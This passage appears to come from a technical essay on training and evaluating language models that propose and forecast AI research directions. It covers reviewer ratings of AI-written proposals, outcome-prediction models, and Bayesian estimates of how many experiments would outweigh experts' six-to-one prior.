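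Low overlap alone does not show that the proposals are bad. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were AI-written. They gave the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers 71. For presentation, the scores were 58 and 63. The gap in expected success was widest, at 26 points, for proposals that matched no human paper. But the reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-written, and this suspicion may have lowered those proposals' ratings.

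Models that matched more human ideas did not consistently get higher ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and got the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few and got the highest. Matching the experts' choices is a different goal from being right, and Zhong and colleagues measured only the first directly. For the second, they had only reviewers' predictions of whether the ideas would succeed.

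### Predicting results

Other researchers train models to predict results before anyone runs the experiment. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, each labeled with the idea that scored higher on a benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs picked the winner 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its choices was right 71.4% of the time.

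These labels are results, but fewer of them are independent than the number of pairs suggests. A leaderboard with ten ideas can provide 45 pairs, but they all come from the same ten measured scores. Leaderboards also leave out most of the ideas that failed, because researchers had little reason to publish them.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) includes a test on unpublished projects, whose results no model could have read. Its system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time. A verdict with that accuracy shifts the log-odds by 0.56 nats, so the lab would need more than three independent verdicts to offset its experts' preference for A over C. Four answers from the same model would not be independent. Some of the evidence in each verdict may already be in the prior if the model learned from the same papers as the experts.

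Human experts sometimes know which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test with 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry, experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% on those they considered predictable. In the social-science forecasts described earlier, by contrast, confident people were less accurate. In fields where experts can tell which results they can predict, a lab could ask them how predictable each comparison is and temper the prior more for those they consider unpredictable.

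### Training on executed experiments

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, come closest to training a model on the lab's kind of evidence. Their policy proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, and the outcome is the change in that model's error compared with a standard recipe. Training the small model once can take 45 GPU-hours, and a typical reinforcement-learning run needs about 25,600 outcomes, which would cost more than $16 million.

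They therefore ran 300 proposals and gave 100 of the results to a second language model, which predicted the gain from each new proposal. The predicted gain was the reward. From time to time, the researchers ran the proposals with the highest predictions and added the real results to the predictor's record to counter the winner's curse. Without these new results, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

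The table shows results on tasks the policy had not trained on. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary language models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

| Method | Average gain, ordinary models | Share that made things worse | Average gain, diffusion models | Share that made things worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no training | −7.9 | 70.4% | −4.2 | 59.7% |
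| Trained to imitate the 300 proposals | −12.2 | 71.5% | −3.1 | 54.2% |
| Trained to imitate only the successful ones | −23.0 | 66.5% | −3.7 | 52.8% |
| GPT-6-sol, shown the 300 results | 6.2 | 29.6% | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| Trained on predicted gains | 17.1 | 39.2% | 7.1 | 7.6% |

The method in the third row imitates only the proposals that worked, so it is the fine-tuning counterpart of the lab's keep-or-discard procedure. On ordinary models it did worse than no training, and on diffusion models it did only slightly better. A few hundred results, some of which succeeded by luck, were apparently too few for this method. The predictor made better use of similar data because it could generalize from failures as well as successes.

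The policy trained on predicted gains had the highest average gain but failed more often than GPT-6-sol. Lin and colleagues state its training objective without a KL penalty, so only the limit on each update and the length of training kept the policy near its starting point.

### How many experiments would overturn six-to-one odds

The failure rates in this study allow a rough estimate of how much evidence one research experiment provides. Suppose that experiments in an ordinary direction fail 70.4% of the time, the rate for the untrained model's proposals for ordinary language models, and that experiments in a good direction fail 39.2% of the time, the rate for the trained model's proposals. Suppose also that the experiments are independent, that either A or C is good and the other ordinary, and that the lab records only whether each experiment succeeds.

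A success is then 0.608/0.296 = 2.05 times as likely in a good direction, which gives 0.72 nats of evidence that the direction is good. A failure gives 0.59 nats of evidence that it is not. Averaged over both results, one experiment gives about 0.2 nats of evidence.

If C is the good direction, running one experiment in A and one in C moves the log-odds toward C by 0.41 nats on average. The experts' six-to-one preference for A is 1.79 nats, so offsetting it takes an average of about 4.4 experiments in each direction, or about nine in all. For a 95% chance that C is ahead, the lab would need about 21 in each direction, or 42 in all. At 45 GPU-hours per experiment, nine experiments take about 400 GPU-hours and 42 take about 1,900.

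Each experiment would give more information if the lab recorded the size of the gain, and less if the experiments shared errors. At the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier for pilots, the effective number of experiments could never reach the 4.4 needed to overturn the experts' judgment on average, however many the lab ran. The lab would first have to reduce the correlation by varying the teams and setups.

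### Pooling evidence across projects

A lab that could run only one experiment in A and one in C could not overturn its experts' judgment on that project, because the strongest result in C's favor, a success for C and a failure for A, provides only 1.31 nats of evidence. But running the same small experiments across many projects can show whether the experts are generally overconfident.

Suppose that in each of many past projects the experts favored one direction over another by six to one. Either those odds are right on average, or the experts overstate their log-odds by a factor of two and the right odds are about 2.4 to 1. Running one experiment in each direction, with the success rates above, provides an average of only 0.009 nats of evidence about which of these is true. Over 340 projects the evidence adds up to about 3 nats on average, or odds of about 20 to 1, although no single project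 provides enough evidence to reverse which direction is favored.

If the experts turn out to be overconfident, their six-to-one preference for A counts for only 0.9 nats in later decisions, and one success for C and one failure for A are enough to put C ahead.

The formula for π* does not do this pooling, because when each project has its own distribution, the optimum for one project depends only on that project's prior and rewards. Pooling has to come from a prior with adjustable confidence, from a reward model that learns from many projects, or from the way a neural network's update on one project changes its behavior on others. A lab can adjust the prior's confidence without training a model, by estimating a tempering exponent from its past projects.

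*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gives evidence that results from one research setting can improve judgments about another. It uses more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, which took over 171,000 GPU-hours to produce. When a model predicted outcomes for one family of language models, having records from three other families cut the loss from choosing worse experiments by 78% compared with having no records. In repeated rounds of research, records from the same setting increased the best gain by 15.8%, and records from other settings increased it by 11.6%.

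Pooling works only when projects share a habit or mechanism. Those settings all concern language models. Scientific Judge, trained on other fields, improved by only 3 to 6 points on biology. A lab that corrected its biologists' confidence using results from machine learning could make that confidence less accurate.

### The experiment that is still missing

Apparently nobody has yet trained a policy to imitate experts' choices of research direction, trained it further on research results under a KL penalty, and compared several KL weights. Scientific Judge used citations as the reward and Scientific Thinker used a judge trained on citations, each with one fixed KL weight. TIGER learned from ratings, and Lin and colleagues used measured results without a penalty. Mule and colleagues trained a model to imitate written reasoning before rewarding correct forecasts, but that reasoning came from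 GPT-5 or published papers, not from records of experts' choices.

The experiments that did vary the weight were on games and mathematics, where outcomes take little compute to obtain or are nearly certain. They show that the weight matters, but give little guidance on what it should be when each outcome provides 0.2 nats of evidence and takes 45 GPU-hours.

The expensive part of such an experiment, the research results, may already exist. Researchers could show experts the candidate experiments in a set of records like those 2,600, hide the results, and ask which they would run. A policy trained on those choices would be a real human prior. The researchers could then train this policy on the results of some projects, using several KL weights, and test each version on the remaining projects. This would show whether the best weight is close to the one calculated from the number and noise of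 the outcomes.
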